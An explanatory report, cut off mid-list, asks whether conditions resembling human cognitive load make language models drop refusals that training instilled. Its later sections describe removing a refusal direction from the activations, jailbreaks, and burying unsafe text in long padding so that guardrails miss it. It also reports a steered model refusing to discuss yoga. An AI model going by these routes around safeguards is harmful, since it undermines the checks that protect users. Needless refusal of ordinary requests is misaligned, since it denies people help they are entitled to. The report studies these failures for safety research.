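# What plays the role of cognitive load for language models, and what it shows about behaviour that training suppressed

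## What does distraction reveal in people, and why ask about language models?

Cognitive load is a demand on limited mental capacity that leaves less of it for deliberate control. Psychologists impose it in the laboratory by having participants remember a long number while making a choice, or answer within a few seconds. Under this load, people sometimes fall back on responses they normally suppress. For example, a dieter might choose chocolate, or a physicist might agree that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. Some psychologists infer that people who change their minds often retain their earlier evaluation and keep suppressing it.

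One might draw a similar inference about large language models, the programs behind chat assistants. Developers first train them on large amounts of text, then train them again to act as assistants, which includes declining harmful requests. The second round of training makes some behaviour rare, but it still reappears at times, for instance when a user writes in a language with little text in the training data. To judge whether such lapses resemble those of a distracted person, we first need to know what the experiments on people establish, which is narrower than it first appears.

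### Dual attitudes

In social psychology, an attitude is an evaluation of something, such as a food, a brand or a group of people. In 2000 the psychologists Wilson, Lindsey and Schooler proposed that a new attitude can override an old one without replacing it, whereas most theories of attitude change had assumed replacement. On their model, the person then has dual attitudes toward the same thing: an older one that comes to mind automatically and a newer, deliberate one that takes effort to retrieve. The newer attitude governs behaviour only when the person has the capacity to retrieve it and it then overrides the older one.

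It follows that a questionnaire picks up only the deliberate attitude, so studies that relied on questionnaires may have overstated how easily people change their minds. Anything that uses up mental capacity at the moment of choice should also make the automatic attitude guide behaviour again, even if nobody has argued for it.

Testing the second consequence requires a measure of the automatic attitude that does not rely on self-report. The usual one is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a computer task in which participants sort pictures and words using two keys, each assigned to two categories. If someone sorts faster when chocolate shares a key with pleasant words than when fruit does, researchers infer an automatic preference for chocolate over fruit. Friese, Wänke and Plessner (2006) used the IAT in *Implicit Consumer Preferences and Their Influence on Product Choice*, as most of the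 field has, though they concede that the score is only relative and that processes other than association contribute to it.

### Two load experiments

A study of snack choice shows how the method works. In *When impulses take over*, Friese, Hofmann and Wänke (2008) recruited 88 women studying psychology at Basel and analysed data from 85. Each woman first rated fruit and chocolate on a questionnaire. Between two and eighteen days later, she took an Implicit Association Test (IAT) on the same two categories in the laboratory. She was then given a number to remember, which had one digit for half the women and eight for the other half. While remembering it, she picked five items from a selection of twenty apples, tangerines and small chocolate bars.

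Among the women remembering one digit, the earlier rating predicted the choice well (a regression slope of 0.53) and the IAT did not (−0.04). Among those remembering eight digits, the slope was 0.03 for the rating and 0.44 for the IAT. The average number of chocolates hardly changed, from 2.64 with one digit to 2.67 with eight, so counting chocolates alone would have missed the effect. Load changed which women took the chocolate, from those who had said they liked it to those who liked it on the automatic measure.

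The 2006 study used time pressure instead. Friese and colleagues recruited 95 passers-by in Heidelberg's shopping district and kept the data of 92. Each chose between a set of branded groceries and a set of generic ones of equal value. Some had unlimited time, while others had five seconds, with a countdown bar on the screen. When a person's stated and automatic preferences agreed, time pressure made almost no difference (82% and 83% chose accordingly). When the two differed, 90% followed their stated preference with unlimited time and 38% did under time pressure. The drop is striking, but the percentages and the test statistic fit nine people out of ten against five out of thirteen, so the main result rests on about 23 shoppers. The 2008 paper lists the small sample among the reasons for doing a better study.

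People with capacity to spare act on the attitude they profess. Remembering the eight digits takes up capacity but adds nothing about chocolate. Such a condition is content-neutral, meaning that it gives no instruction, example or reason to show the suppressed behaviour. If people then act on their automatic attitude, they must already have had it, and something that needs capacity must have kept it from showing.

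The participants in Basel and Heidelberg had two attitudes that sometimes differed, but neither experiment established which had formed first, because nobody had recorded the order.

### Early beliefs in trained minds

Research on scientific reasoning gives clearer evidence on this point, because a childhood belief plainly comes before the training that contradicts it. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston tested whether physical scientists still tend towards teleological explanation, which explains a natural thing by a purpose it serves. According to Bostonia's *the natural design default* (2013), they asked 80 scientists at universities such as Harvard, Yale and MIT to judge statements about why natural events and objects occur. One group had no time limit and the other had about three seconds for each statement. The hurried scientists accepted more of the purpose-based explanations. In *Professional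 physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), the researchers treat teleological explanation as a cognitive default that scientists explicitly reject but fall back on when their resources for processing information run short.

Academics in the humanities showed the same pattern in a follow-up, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. They accepted fewer such statements than college students did, and no more than the physical scientists did. The researchers concluded that a long education of any kind partly masks the early belief, and that specialised scientific training does not mask it any further.

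People in a hurry make more mistakes of every kind, so a rise in wrong answers would prove little by itself. Earlier experiments on undergraduates therefore included control statements. Hurrying led the students to accept more unwarranted claims about purpose, but they made no more errors on the controls. One would expect this selective effect if a specific suppressed tendency had returned.

*How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding* describes parallel findings on the concept of life. Undergraduates under time pressure make the preschooler's mistake of classifying moving but lifeless things as alive. Patients with Alzheimer's disease make the same mistake without time pressure, and they define life by motion when asked. Early beliefs can also affect adults who are under no load. *The effect of abstract versus concrete framing on judgments* notes in its review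 of this work that adults with years of schooling confirm that rocks consist of matter faster than they confirm it of air, where intuition and physics disagree.

### Motivation and opportunity

In the MODE model, which the psychologist Russell Fazio proposed in 1990, holding back an automatic response takes both motivation and opportunity. The letters stand for motivation and opportunity as determinants of how attitudes guide behaviour. Fazio and Olson, in *The MODE model*, describe opportunity, meaning time and mental resources, as a gate. A motivated person can correct for an automatic reaction if the gate is open. If the person is tired or has to answer at once, the automatic reaction is likely to determine the response, however much they want to correct it.

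An early experiment by Sanbonmatsu and Fazio varied both motivation and opportunity. Participants read about two department stores, one better overall and the other with the better camera department, and formed a general impression of each. They then had to say where they would buy a camera. To pick the right store, they had to recall the details instead of relying on their general impressions. The researchers raised motivation for some participants by telling them they would have to justify their choice in public, and limited opportunity for some by hurrying them. Only participants with both the motivation and the time tended to choose the store with the better camera department.

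Load takes away only the opportunity to hold back. A distracted dieter may eat cake despite wanting to resist as much as ever, while one who has just heard a good argument for dessert may eat it because they no longer want to resist. An observer who sees only the eating cannot tell which happened. Research on alcohol reviewed by Fazio and Olson comes closer to separating activation from inhibition. Moderate drinking impaired people's ability to inhibit a prejudiced response but did not change the automatic activation of prejudiced associations. Fazio and Olson also acknowledge pursuing the evidence on opportunity "with less vigor" than the evidence on motivation, and the literature they review has the same imbalance.

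### Is there a second attitude at all?

Fazio argues that memory holds a single attitude, not dual attitudes. In this view, answering a questionnaire is verbal behaviour like any other. It starts with the attitude that comes to mind on reading the question, and the respondent may then consider further facts, personal standards and the likely reaction of the audience. Load only cuts these later steps short. The IAT and similar tests measure the attitude early, while questionnaires measure it after this further thought, so a gap between the two does not prove that a second attitude is stored.

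Petty, Briñol and DeMarree (2007), in *The Meta–Cognitive Model (MCM) of Attitudes*, take a position between the two. Memory can link one thing to both a good and a bad evaluation, and a person can tag either link as true or false. A smoker who has turned against smoking still has the link from smoking to good, now tagged as false, alongside a newer link to bad. The tag attaches to the link, not directly to smoking, so it takes longer to retrieve than the evaluation. A quick measure therefore detects only the evaluation, while a slow one detects the tag as well. When the rejected evaluation is a former attitude, Petty and his co-workers call the account PAST, for "Prior Attitudes are Still There".

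They have some direct evidence for it. In one experiment, participants were first conditioned to like or dislike a stranger, then learned about the stranger's opinions, which gave them reason to feel the opposite. Their considered ratings followed the new information, but the automatic measure reflected both the old evaluation and the new. Unlike in the snack study, the experimenters controlled which attitude came first. *Easier Done Than Undone* (Gregg, Seibt and Banaji, 2006) reports a matching asymmetry with imaginary social groups, where an automatic preference for one group was easy to create but harder to reverse.

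The tag account also complicates every load experiment, because an automatic reaction need not be the older one. Suppose a contented smoker sees a campaign with photographs of diseased lungs, starts to feel slight disgust on opening a packet, and then decides that the campaign is manipulative and rejects it. The automatic disgust is now newer than the smoker's favourable attitude to smoking, and a load would presumably bring it out. *Of Two Minds* reports experiments in which people formed both kinds of attitude to the same person at the same time, the explicit one from descriptions of what the person had done and the implicit one from words flashed too briefly to notice.

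A more radical school holds that memory stores no evaluations. On this view, people construct an attitude each time from whatever comes to mind, and a person in a hurry constructs it from less. Fazio answers that this leads to a regress. If I judge a new car by its attributes, my liking for those attributes must come from somewhere, and at some point earlier learning must have stored an evaluation. This is a good argument against the claim that memory stores no evaluations at all, but a particular answer given under load could still be a quick construction rather than a memory.

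All of these accounts predict that load weakens a correction. They differ over whether what lies underneath is a complete second attitude, a link that was tagged too late, or a tendency to arrive at the same hasty answer every time. Telling them apart takes more evidence than a load experiment provides, such as a record of what the person thought before the change.

### How well the effects replicate

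The results are less uniform than the textbook cases. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* reports an experiment in which 543 people answered moral dilemmas under time pressure and 559 answered after a delay. The hurried group chose the utilitarian answer, which sacrifices one person to save several, in 48.6% of cases and the delayed group in 45.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A smaller experiment, with 143 people under cognitive load and 168 without, also found no significant difference, and its slight tendency was in the opposite direction. These null results are consistent with the chocolate study, which also found no change in the average, but they count against the simpler idea that load pushes everyone towards the same gut response.

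In experiments by van Dillen, Papies and Hofmann (2013), in *Turning a blind eye to temptation*, load reduced cravings for attractive food and increased the number of healthy choices. Shiv and Fedorikhin's early work in *Heart and Mind in Conflict*, which started much of this literature, had suggested the opposite, using a choice between chocolate cake and fruit salad. Van Dillen and colleagues explain their result by proposing that noticing how tempting something is also takes capacity. If so, load can weaken both the impulse and the control over it, and the direction of the effect depends on which it weakens more.

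Results are often mixed. *The Dual Process model* combined a second task with time pressure to study how people judge side effects. People call a harmful side effect intentional more readily than a helpful one, and load was predicted to widen this gap. Only judgements of helpful side effects moved as predicted, possibly because judgements of harmful ones were already near the top of the scale.

Ego depletion, the related idea that exertion drains a store of self-control, is less well supported. The 2008 paper by Friese and colleagues relied on it for two further studies of eating and drinking, with 66 and 46 participants. In 2016 Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues coordinated a replication of one depletion task in 23 laboratories and found an effect close to zero, so evidence from depletion should carry little weight here. The work on early beliefs looks better supported. Several further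 experiments between 2009 and 2020 used the same time limit design for each statement and also found that adults were drawn to explanations based on purpose.

### What training does to a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts ordinary text well. Ordinary text includes abuse and instructions for crimes, so a model fresh from pretraining can continue those too. Post-training is the training after pretraining that turns this text predictor into an assistant and teaches it what to refuse. A refusal is a model's declining to carry out a request that its training marked as harmful. Behaviour that a model showed, or would have shown, before later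 training made it rare in ordinary use is suppressed behaviour. (Whether it survives in the weights is a separate matter.)

The weights stay fixed when someone uses the model, but the text in its context window changes. The context window is the limited span of text that the model can take into account at once, and it holds the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the latest question. Each token in this text has its own list of numbers, called activations, which every layer of the model updates. A list of four thousand numbers is a point in a space of four thousand dimensions, and moving the point in a given direction means adding a multiple of one particular list. Researchers have found directions that correspond to recognisable things, such as the sentiment of a text or the truth of a statement.

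Refusal also has a direction in the activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied thirteen openly available chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. For each model, they subtracted the average activations over a set of harmless instructions from the average over a set of harmful ones. The difference gave them a candidate for the refusal direction. They then tested whether changing the activations along this direction affected refusal. When they erased the component along it, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests stopped refusing and produced unsafe text. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. One model, asked for the benefits of yoga, replied that it could not discuss the subject because yoga can be dangerous.

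The second intervention matters as much as the first. Damage to many parts of a model might stop it from refusing, but an arbitrary disturbance seems unlikely to produce a fluent, misplaced refusal. Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal, though their figures show that the effect of erasing it can depend on the system prompt. On a second benchmark, erasing the direction led Llama-2 7B, a small model from Meta, to comply with 79.9% of harmful requests without its default system prompt but only 22.6% with it. For Qwen 7B, from Alibaba, the two figures were close.

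Later work has also found that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusing tasks the model cannot do. Yet steering a model along any of the eleven produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two further results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can mediate refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from the direction for refusal. They found that a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse, can prevent refusal even while the model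 still represents the request as harmful.

Arditi and colleagues showed that refusal in these models depends on something fairly compact that an experimenter can remove. This resembles the human model, in which evaluation and control are separate and behaviour changes when the control fails. But they removed the control by intervening directly inside the models, whereas the human experiments distracted people with an eight-digit number. Their result therefore leaves open whether any ordinary condition of use has a similar effect.

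The analogy with people depends on that last point. The number in the envelope gave the women no reason to prefer chocolate and left them able to choose. Is there a condition that weakens a model's refusals in the same way, giving it no reason to comply and leaving its other abilities largely intact? If so, did the behaviour that then appears exist before post-training, or does the model produce it afresh from the text it is given?

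## What would count as distraction for a language model?

Showing a language model an eight-digit number does not necessarily distract it, because the number stays in the context window however hard the next question is. Models lapse under many other conditions, such as long inputs, extra tasks and unfamiliar languages, and researchers have likened several of these to cognitive load. Unless researchers specify in advance what an effect of load would look like, they can mistake almost any lapse for one.

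### Five tests for a true analogue

The five tests below were put together for this report from the features that made the human experiments informative. Psychologists do not use them as a set, and some of the human experiments would not pass all five.

1. The condition is content-neutral, as the eight digits were in the snack study. If a prompt supplies the behaviour, or an argument for it, the prompt may be the whole explanation.
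2. The effect grows with the amount of the condition. If control draws on a limited capacity, using up more of that capacity should leave less control. An effect that is as strong with ten words of filler as with ten thousand more likely comes from some cue in the wording.
3. Control suffers more than general competence. A model that can no longer add or summarise will probably refuse less reliably too, and that would tell us only that it had stopped working. The control statements in the experiments on purpose-based explanations served to rule this out.
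4. What returns is the earlier behaviour and not noise. Choices under load in the snack study followed the automatic measure, and a model's answers under load should likewise resemble what it produced before post-training.
5. The effect ends when the condition ends. Since load takes away only the opportunity for control, control should come back once the load is gone. A lapse that outlasts the load suggests that something else has changed, such as the motivation.

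Some of these tests are hard to apply. The effect doesn't have to grow smoothly with the amount, because a limited store might work up to some point and then fail all at once. The snack study compared only two amounts, so on this point the tests are stricter for models than the study was for people.

A 99% refusal rate on harmful requests can fall much further than a near-chance score on a difficult exam. A fair comparison of control with competence therefore also requires ordinary tasks that the model performs about as reliably as it refuses harmful requests.

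Identifying the earlier behaviour should be easier in models than in people. Developers can keep a copy of the weights from before post-training and give both versions the same request, whereas the women in Basel could be tested only as they were at the time of the study. The comparison still needs some adjustment, because a model that has only been pretrained continues a text and does not reliably answer questions.

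The simplest form of the last test is too easy to pass, because opening a new conversation always restores the original model. Removing only the load from a conversation in progress and then asking again is more informative.

A condition that fails one of these tests may still be dangerous, but it does not support the inference psychologists draw from cognitive load. Papers that use the phrase "cognitive overload" about language models mostly study attacks that combine overload with some disguise of the harmful request.

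### Is there a capacity to overload?

Load affects people because their working memory can hold only a few pieces of information ready for immediate use. A language model has no obvious counterpart. At each token, its attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier text, can reach any part of the input. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and passes on a weighted average of the information at those tokens. Earlier information doesn't fade, so any limit must arise when the model retrieves and uses it.

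*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) used a test similar to the digit task. It gave five open models, with 4 to 14 billion weights, the same reasoning problems presented in different ways. In some versions the model also had a second task, which was to remember a sequence of three words, count keywords or do arithmetic. The table shows the average accuracy on the main problem.

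| Main problem | No second task | Keeping three words | Counting | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 88.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| Chains of facts | 97.2% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Analogies | 45.0% | 38.5% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

Having to remember three words, the closest match to remembering digits, did not lower the models' accuracy in mathematics and lowered it very little on chains of facts. Three words may be too few to have much effect. But the same models lost far more accuracy in versions that gave them no extra task. Shuffling the statements of several problems together cut accuracy in mathematics from 89.5% to 55.1%. Leaving one element of the problem for the model to infer cut accuracy on chains of facts from 91.3% to 54.4%.

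Gupta and colleagues also trained a small classifier to distinguish high-load from low-load prompts using thirty features of the model's activations. It worked almost perfectly on new problems when the load came from a second task or from shuffling, and they treat its output as an estimate of the load inside the model. But adding a second task changes a prompt in many ways, and a classifier can detect those changes whether or not any capacity is running short. When they steered activations towards the low-load end, scores on two sets of questions about long documents rose by an average of 0.42 points, which is very little if the classifier had found a real bottleneck.

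The n-back task loads memory more directly. People see a stream of letters and report whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. They get worse as N grows, and most of their false matches are on lures, letters that match one near the target position but not at it. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, found the same pattern in 15 pretrained models with 70 million to 14 billion weights. Their median sensitivity (d′, which is zero at chance) fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.52 at N = 6. At N = 2, the models typically answered "match" to 79% of lures that matched a letter next to the target position, and to 4% of other non-matching letters.

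Gong then looked for the cause in the models' attention and activations. When a model missed a true match at N = 2, the attention heads most important for the task had still put their weight on the right letter in 84% of cases. But in more than 90% of false matches on lures, a line next to the target, usually the lure's own, received more attention than the target did. This is what we would expect if the heads search for the current letter, which on those trials appears at the lure. The models still had the information they needed to reject the lure, but their answers made little use of it. A simple classifier could tell from the activations, almost without error, whether a repeated letter was at the target position or beside it, while the model's own answers barely separated the two cases.

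On Gong's account, the content of the other letters spoils the decision. Let s be the difference that a true match makes to the quantity on which the model decides, β the bias that the other letters add, σ_D the spread they add, and σ_z the spread from everything else. If an experimenter removes a share α of the other letters' content, sensitivity becomes

d′ = (s + (1 − α)β) / √((1 − α)²σ_D² + σ_z²)

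Lures make β negative, because they push non-matches towards "match". Removing more of the other letters therefore raises the top of the fraction and lowers the bottom. As expected, removing half of the information about which letter each distractor was, while sparing the target, raised sensitivity in 42 of 43 cases, by a median of 0.60. Removing an arbitrary part of the activations of the same size had almost no effect, and sharpening the attention of the leading heads raised sensitivity by a median of at most 0.05. With half of the distractor information removed, the largest model did better at 3-back than it normally did at 2-back.

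This kind of capacity is odd by human standards. Remembering eight digits burdens a person who is choosing between an apple and a chocolate bar, even though digits have nothing in common with either food. The models in Gong's experiments had trouble because the other items were so similar to the target.

Similar results come from other tasks. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) measures how many associations a model can pick up from a prompt and keep apart. Interference roughly halved that number, which fell in 10 of 11 models. It also impaired recall when the model had only one association to remember, which limited capacity is unlikely to explain.

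In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) measured proactive interference, in which earlier information gets in the way of a later update. The models read a stream in which each of 46 labels received between 3 and 400 successive values, then had to give the latest value for each label. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates. This held for models from 0.6 billion weights up to the large commercial systems available by May 2025, although the larger ones declined more slowly. People's accuracy levels off on tasks of this kind, which psychologists attribute to an ability to let go of outdated associations. Telling the models to forget the earlier values hardly helped, and their errors then clustered around the instruction's position in the stream.

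Length alone does not explain the decline. In one experiment, Wang and Sun fixed the length of the stream and varied how many labels the model had to report. Meta's large model Llama 4 Maverick fell from nearly 100% with two labels to below 5% with 46. Because several ways of adding interference gave similar curves, they infer that all of them draw on a single limited resource, much like human working memory. But each way added more of the same sort of material, so the curves do not show that an unrelated task would draw on that resource too.

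The errors in this study show that the kind of lapse can depend on the amount of load. With little interference, a model that went wrong usually gave a value from just before the latest one. With more, it gave much older values, and at the highest levels it increasingly gave values that had never appeared. An experimenter would therefore see old answers replacing new ones at moderate loads, but a good deal of noise at higher loads. Because the old answers were still in the prompt, their return isn't evidence of what training leaves in the weights.

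Researchers had already disputed whether such failures reflect capacity at all. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) took a model's decline on the n-back task as evidence of a limit like the human one, at about three items. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, objected that some models had not understood the task. Given 2-back instructions, the weakest models gave answers that fitted 1-back almost throughout, which in a person would suggest a misunderstanding of the instructions. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, retrieved the right letter 99% of the time at 2-back, and with worked examples of increasing difficulty it judged about 85% of letters correctly at 10-back.

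Misunderstanding cannot explain everything, because Gong found that a different rule fitted the answers better in only 14 of 90 cases. Hu and Lewis found that models of middling ability started with the right task and drifted towards an easier one. When the researchers planted 1-back answers in the record of one such model, it gave more of them afterwards. A model's own mistakes remain in its context and can keep a lapse going after the original difficulty has passed.

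So language models do have a limited capacity, but it is narrower than human working memory. They do badly when many similar items compete for one answer, and the results of Gupta and colleagues suggest that unrelated work impairs them less. Irrelevant text around a harmful request may therefore impose hardly any such load. All of these experiments measured problem-solving, so they don't show whether refusal would get worse sooner than arithmetic.

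### Ironic processes in people

Daniel Wegner's ironic-process theory (1994) explains why someone who tries not to think of a white bear may think of one anyway. Wegner proposed that suppressing a thought involves two processes. An intentional process searches for something else to think about, which takes effort, while a monitoring process checks for the unwanted thought, which takes very little. Cognitive load hampers the search but leaves the monitoring running, so the white bear keeps coming to mind.

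The theory predicts that, under load, people who try to suppress a thought will have it more often than people who try to concentrate on it, which is more than weakened control alone would produce. It also predicts that the thought will rebound afterwards, with or without load, because the things people used as distractions have become reminders of it.

*Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) pooled 31 studies to test both predictions. Without load, people suppressing a thought had it much less than people concentrating on it, by 1.38 standard deviations across 35 comparisons. Under load, they had it more, by 0.34 standard deviations across seven comparisons. The later rebound was small, at 0.19 standard deviations, and no longer differed reliably from zero after a correction for small-study bias.

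The contrast between load and no load comes from comparing different studies. Most experiments without load relied on participants' own reports of their thoughts, while most with load used indirect measures such as reaction times. Among the studies Wang and colleagues list, the two load comparisons based on self-report show no ironic effect, and the one comparison without load that used an indirect measure shows a large one, of 0.99. Wang and colleagues suggest that the type of measure may matter alongside load, and on these figures it could account for much of the difference.

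The comparison group raises a further doubt. Load makes people who are trying to concentrate on a thought have it less often. People trying to suppress the thought can therefore have it more often than the concentrators do, even if they have it no more often than they would with no instruction.

Niczyporuk (2025) is more sceptical still. In *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, she reviewed this research together with experiments on suppressing memories, and concluded that healthy people can suppress thoughts effectively and that researchers have not convincingly demonstrated paradoxical effects. Wallaert, Ward and Mann (2023), in *Taming the white bear*, found that motivation made a difference even under high load. People suppressed a thought more successfully when the experimenters weakened the pressure to rebel against the instruction.

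### The white bear study of language models

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, November 2025) applies this paradigm to language models and is the closest direct transfer of a human load experiment. A program generated about 5,000 prompts, each of which names a topic, gives an instruction of the form "do not mention X", and continues with up to 1,024 tokens of filler.

The researchers used three kinds of filler. Semantic filler was coherent text on the topic that avoided the forbidden word. If a prompt about farm animals ruled out sheep, for example, the filler might discuss cows and pigs. Syntactic filler was grammatical but nearly meaningless, and repetition restated the surrounding text. The researchers tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-weight model from OpenAI. They recorded the probability that each model assigned to the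 forbidden word as the next token after the filler, without having the models generate any text.

Their main measure expresses a change in this probability in bits, where one bit is a doubling:

Δ(ℓ) = log₂ p(X at load ℓ) − average log₂ p(X at the highest load)

Here ℓ is the filler's length, ranked from 0 to 1 within each model, and the highest load is the top 5% of lengths. Mann and colleagues count a positive value as ironic rebound. They reason that the longest filler dilutes the instruction most and so shows the model's natural probability for the word.

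On this measure, rebound appeared immediately after the instruction in nearly every model. Mann and colleagues report that semantic filler produced the most rebound, syntactic filler less and repetition the least. But when they summed the positive rebound over all lengths, semantic filler gave the largest total in only five of the nine models. In Bloom-560M, the total for repetition was slightly higher than for semantic filler, at 4.35 against 4.26. In Qwen3-14B, syntactic filler gave the largest total, 3.64, and the other two kinds each gave about 2.3.

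GPT-OSS-20B showed almost no rebound with semantic or syntactic filler (totals of 0.09 and 0.15) and none with repetition, although larger models otherwise tended to show somewhat more rebound than smaller ones. Mann and colleagues suspect that the cause is a larger share of synthetic data in the model's fine-tuning or some difference in its architecture, but they did not test either idea.

Mann and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by disabling its attention heads one at a time. Disabling most of the more than one thousand heads made little difference. Heads in the early layers tended to lower the probability of the forbidden word, while the middle layers contained some heads that strongly lowered it and others that strongly raised it. Between 15 and 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. They describe the model as starting to follow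 the instruction and then partly undoing the effect.

### Rebound or a recent word?

The main measure is seriously flawed because it compares each load with the highest load under the same instruction, so it must approach zero at the highest load whatever the model does. A positive value at a lower load means only that the forbidden word was more probable after short filler than after long filler.

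Simple priming would produce that pattern. Language models tend to make a word more probable when it has just occurred in the text, and "do not mention sheep" contains "sheep". Suppose a model gives "sheep" a probability of 1 in 16 straight after the instruction and 1 in 1,024 after the longest filler. The measure then shows a rebound of six bits. But suppose the same model would have given "sheep" a probability of 1 in 4 after a sentence that merely mentioned sheep. The instruction then cut the probability to a quarter of that, so the measure has counted successful suppression as a rebound.

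The choice of models makes priming more plausible. GPT-2 Small and Pythia-410M showed the effect even though they were never trained to follow instructions and so had no learned obedience to lose. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained extensively to follow instructions, did not show it. This evidence is not decisive, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct also had such training and did show the effect. The analysis of attention heads is not decisive either, because a head that copies any recent word would look like it amplifies forbidden ones.

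Mann and colleagues designed a better control, using matched prompts of the same length without the instruction. Their score is the forbidden word's log-probability without the instruction minus its log-probability with it, so a negative score would mean that the instruction had made the word more likely. But they report their findings on rebound with the other measure. Even the matched prompts would not rule out priming, because a prompt without the instruction may never name the word. The comparison also needs prompts that mention the word without forbidding it. Human experiments meet this requirement, because the people who concentrate on the white bear have heard of it too.

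Even if one accepts the study's measure, its use of filler text as an analogue of load has problems. The syntactic filler is close to content-neutral, but a passage about cows and pigs makes "sheep" a more likely next word with or without a prohibition. Mann and colleagues write that rebound intensifies with longer filler, but their own figures show the reverse. In every case where there was any positive rebound, it dropped to half its peak within the first quarter of the load range. Under Wegner's theory, more load should have made it stronger.

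The experiment also lacks the comparisons needed to distinguish a failure of control from other changes. Mann and colleagues did not test the models on an unrelated task with the same filler, so the filler may have impaired other tasks just as much as it impaired following the instruction. They also did not remove the filler to see whether the instruction's effect returned. As they acknowledge, a shift in the probability of one word does not necessarily change behaviour, because a model can assign a word more probability and still not write it.

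Even a better-controlled version would test an instruction in the prompt. An instruction such as "Do not mention sheep" can lose influence as more text follows it. Post-training changes the model's weights, and adding text to the prompt doesn't alter them. A model may therefore disregard something a thousand tokens earlier in the prompt without resuming behaviour that training had suppressed. To find out whether load can bring such behaviour back, an experimenter has to put neutral filler around requests that the model learned to refuse, then count the refusals.

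## Does a longer context weaken refusal by itself?

For a language model, a long stretch of irrelevant text is the closest equivalent to the eight-digit number that people hold in memory during cognitive load experiments. The text gives the model no reason to comply with a harmful request, and an experimenter can add as much of it as the context window will hold. One reason to expect an effect is that every additional token competes for the model's attention.

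### How length dilutes attention

An attention head computes its weights from relevance scores, one for each earlier token. The usual conversion, softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides the result by the total. Suppose that one token, perhaps the word that makes a request harmful, scores a points higher than each of n filler tokens. Its weight is then

w = e^a / (e^a + n)

If the important token's score is higher than each filler token's by a = 6, it gets e^a, or about 403, times as much attention as each of them. Among 1,000 filler tokens, it gets 403/1,403, or about 0.29, of the head's attention. Among 100,000, it gets about 0.004 with the same score. Researchers call this attention dilution, and it happens with any fixed advantage. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that if the scores stay within fixed limits, every weight shrinks in proportion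 to 1/n, where n is the number of tokens.

To keep a weight of 0.29 among 100,000 fillers, the token's advantage would have to grow by ln 100, or about 4.6, to 10.6. Developers can supply this growth by multiplying all the scores by a factor that rises with the length of the text. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, describe such rescaling as widely used. If the factor is s ln n, the weight of the important token becomes

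w = 1 / (1 + n^(1 − sa))

As the text gets longer, this approaches 1 if sa is greater than 1, and 0 if sa is less than 1. The correction therefore preserves attention to a token that already stands out enough, but not to one that stands out only a little. Hayase and Karakida prove a more general result, in which the right strength depends on how many competitors score nearly as high as the leading token. If the correction is too weak, the leading candidates receive similar amounts of attention, and if it is too strong, attention collapses onto very few tokens. According to *AdaRoPE* (2026), the heads within a model also differ in how much scaling they need, so a single factor for all is not enough.

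Other designs reduce the competition for attention. Some alternatives to softmax can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) examines a method that ranks the documents in the input and lets the model attend only to a shortlist. Developers can also partly correct a finished model. In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025), replacing softmax after pretraining improved the handling of long text, though less than training with the replacement from the start. A model also has many attention heads in many layers, so information that gets little weight in one head may still be picked up by another.

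Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, measured how much dilution remains in practice. They tested fifteen guardrails, which are separate models that classify text as safe or unsafe, by placing an unsafe passage in neutral Wikipedia text of 256 to 32,768 words. The guardrails caught 76% of the unsafe passages at the shortest length and 25% at the longest. When copies of the unsafe passage filled the same space, the share caught fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, and a smaller part from length itself.

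In the six guardrails where it was measured, attention from the verdict token to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of between 3.0 and 5.1, and the model's preference for the verdict "unsafe" shrank with it. The text had grown 128-fold, so attention fell much less than expected from the formula with a fixed advantage.

But a guardrail can fail more easily than a chat model, because it classifies the whole text, and a short unsafe passage in thirty thousand words of encyclopedia may have little effect on its verdict. A chat model has to find the request in order to carry it out. If the surrounding text hides the request, the model can neither refuse it nor comply. For length to bring back suppressed behaviour, the model must still identify the request but no longer identify the reason to refuse it.

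### Padding around harmful tasks

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, looked for such an effect in agents, language models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling software tools. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark with 44 harmful tasks in eight categories, such as fraud and disinformation, and benign tasks for comparison. The tools are simulated, so no agent posts or buys anything real. Each task comes in four versions, and the researchers chose the easiest, which includes step-by-step instructions and a hint about the first tool. They wanted any failure to come from the length of the context, not from a lack of skill.

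Around each task they placed up to 200,000 tokens of padding, of one of four kinds:

- tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary
- passages of fiction with no relation to the task
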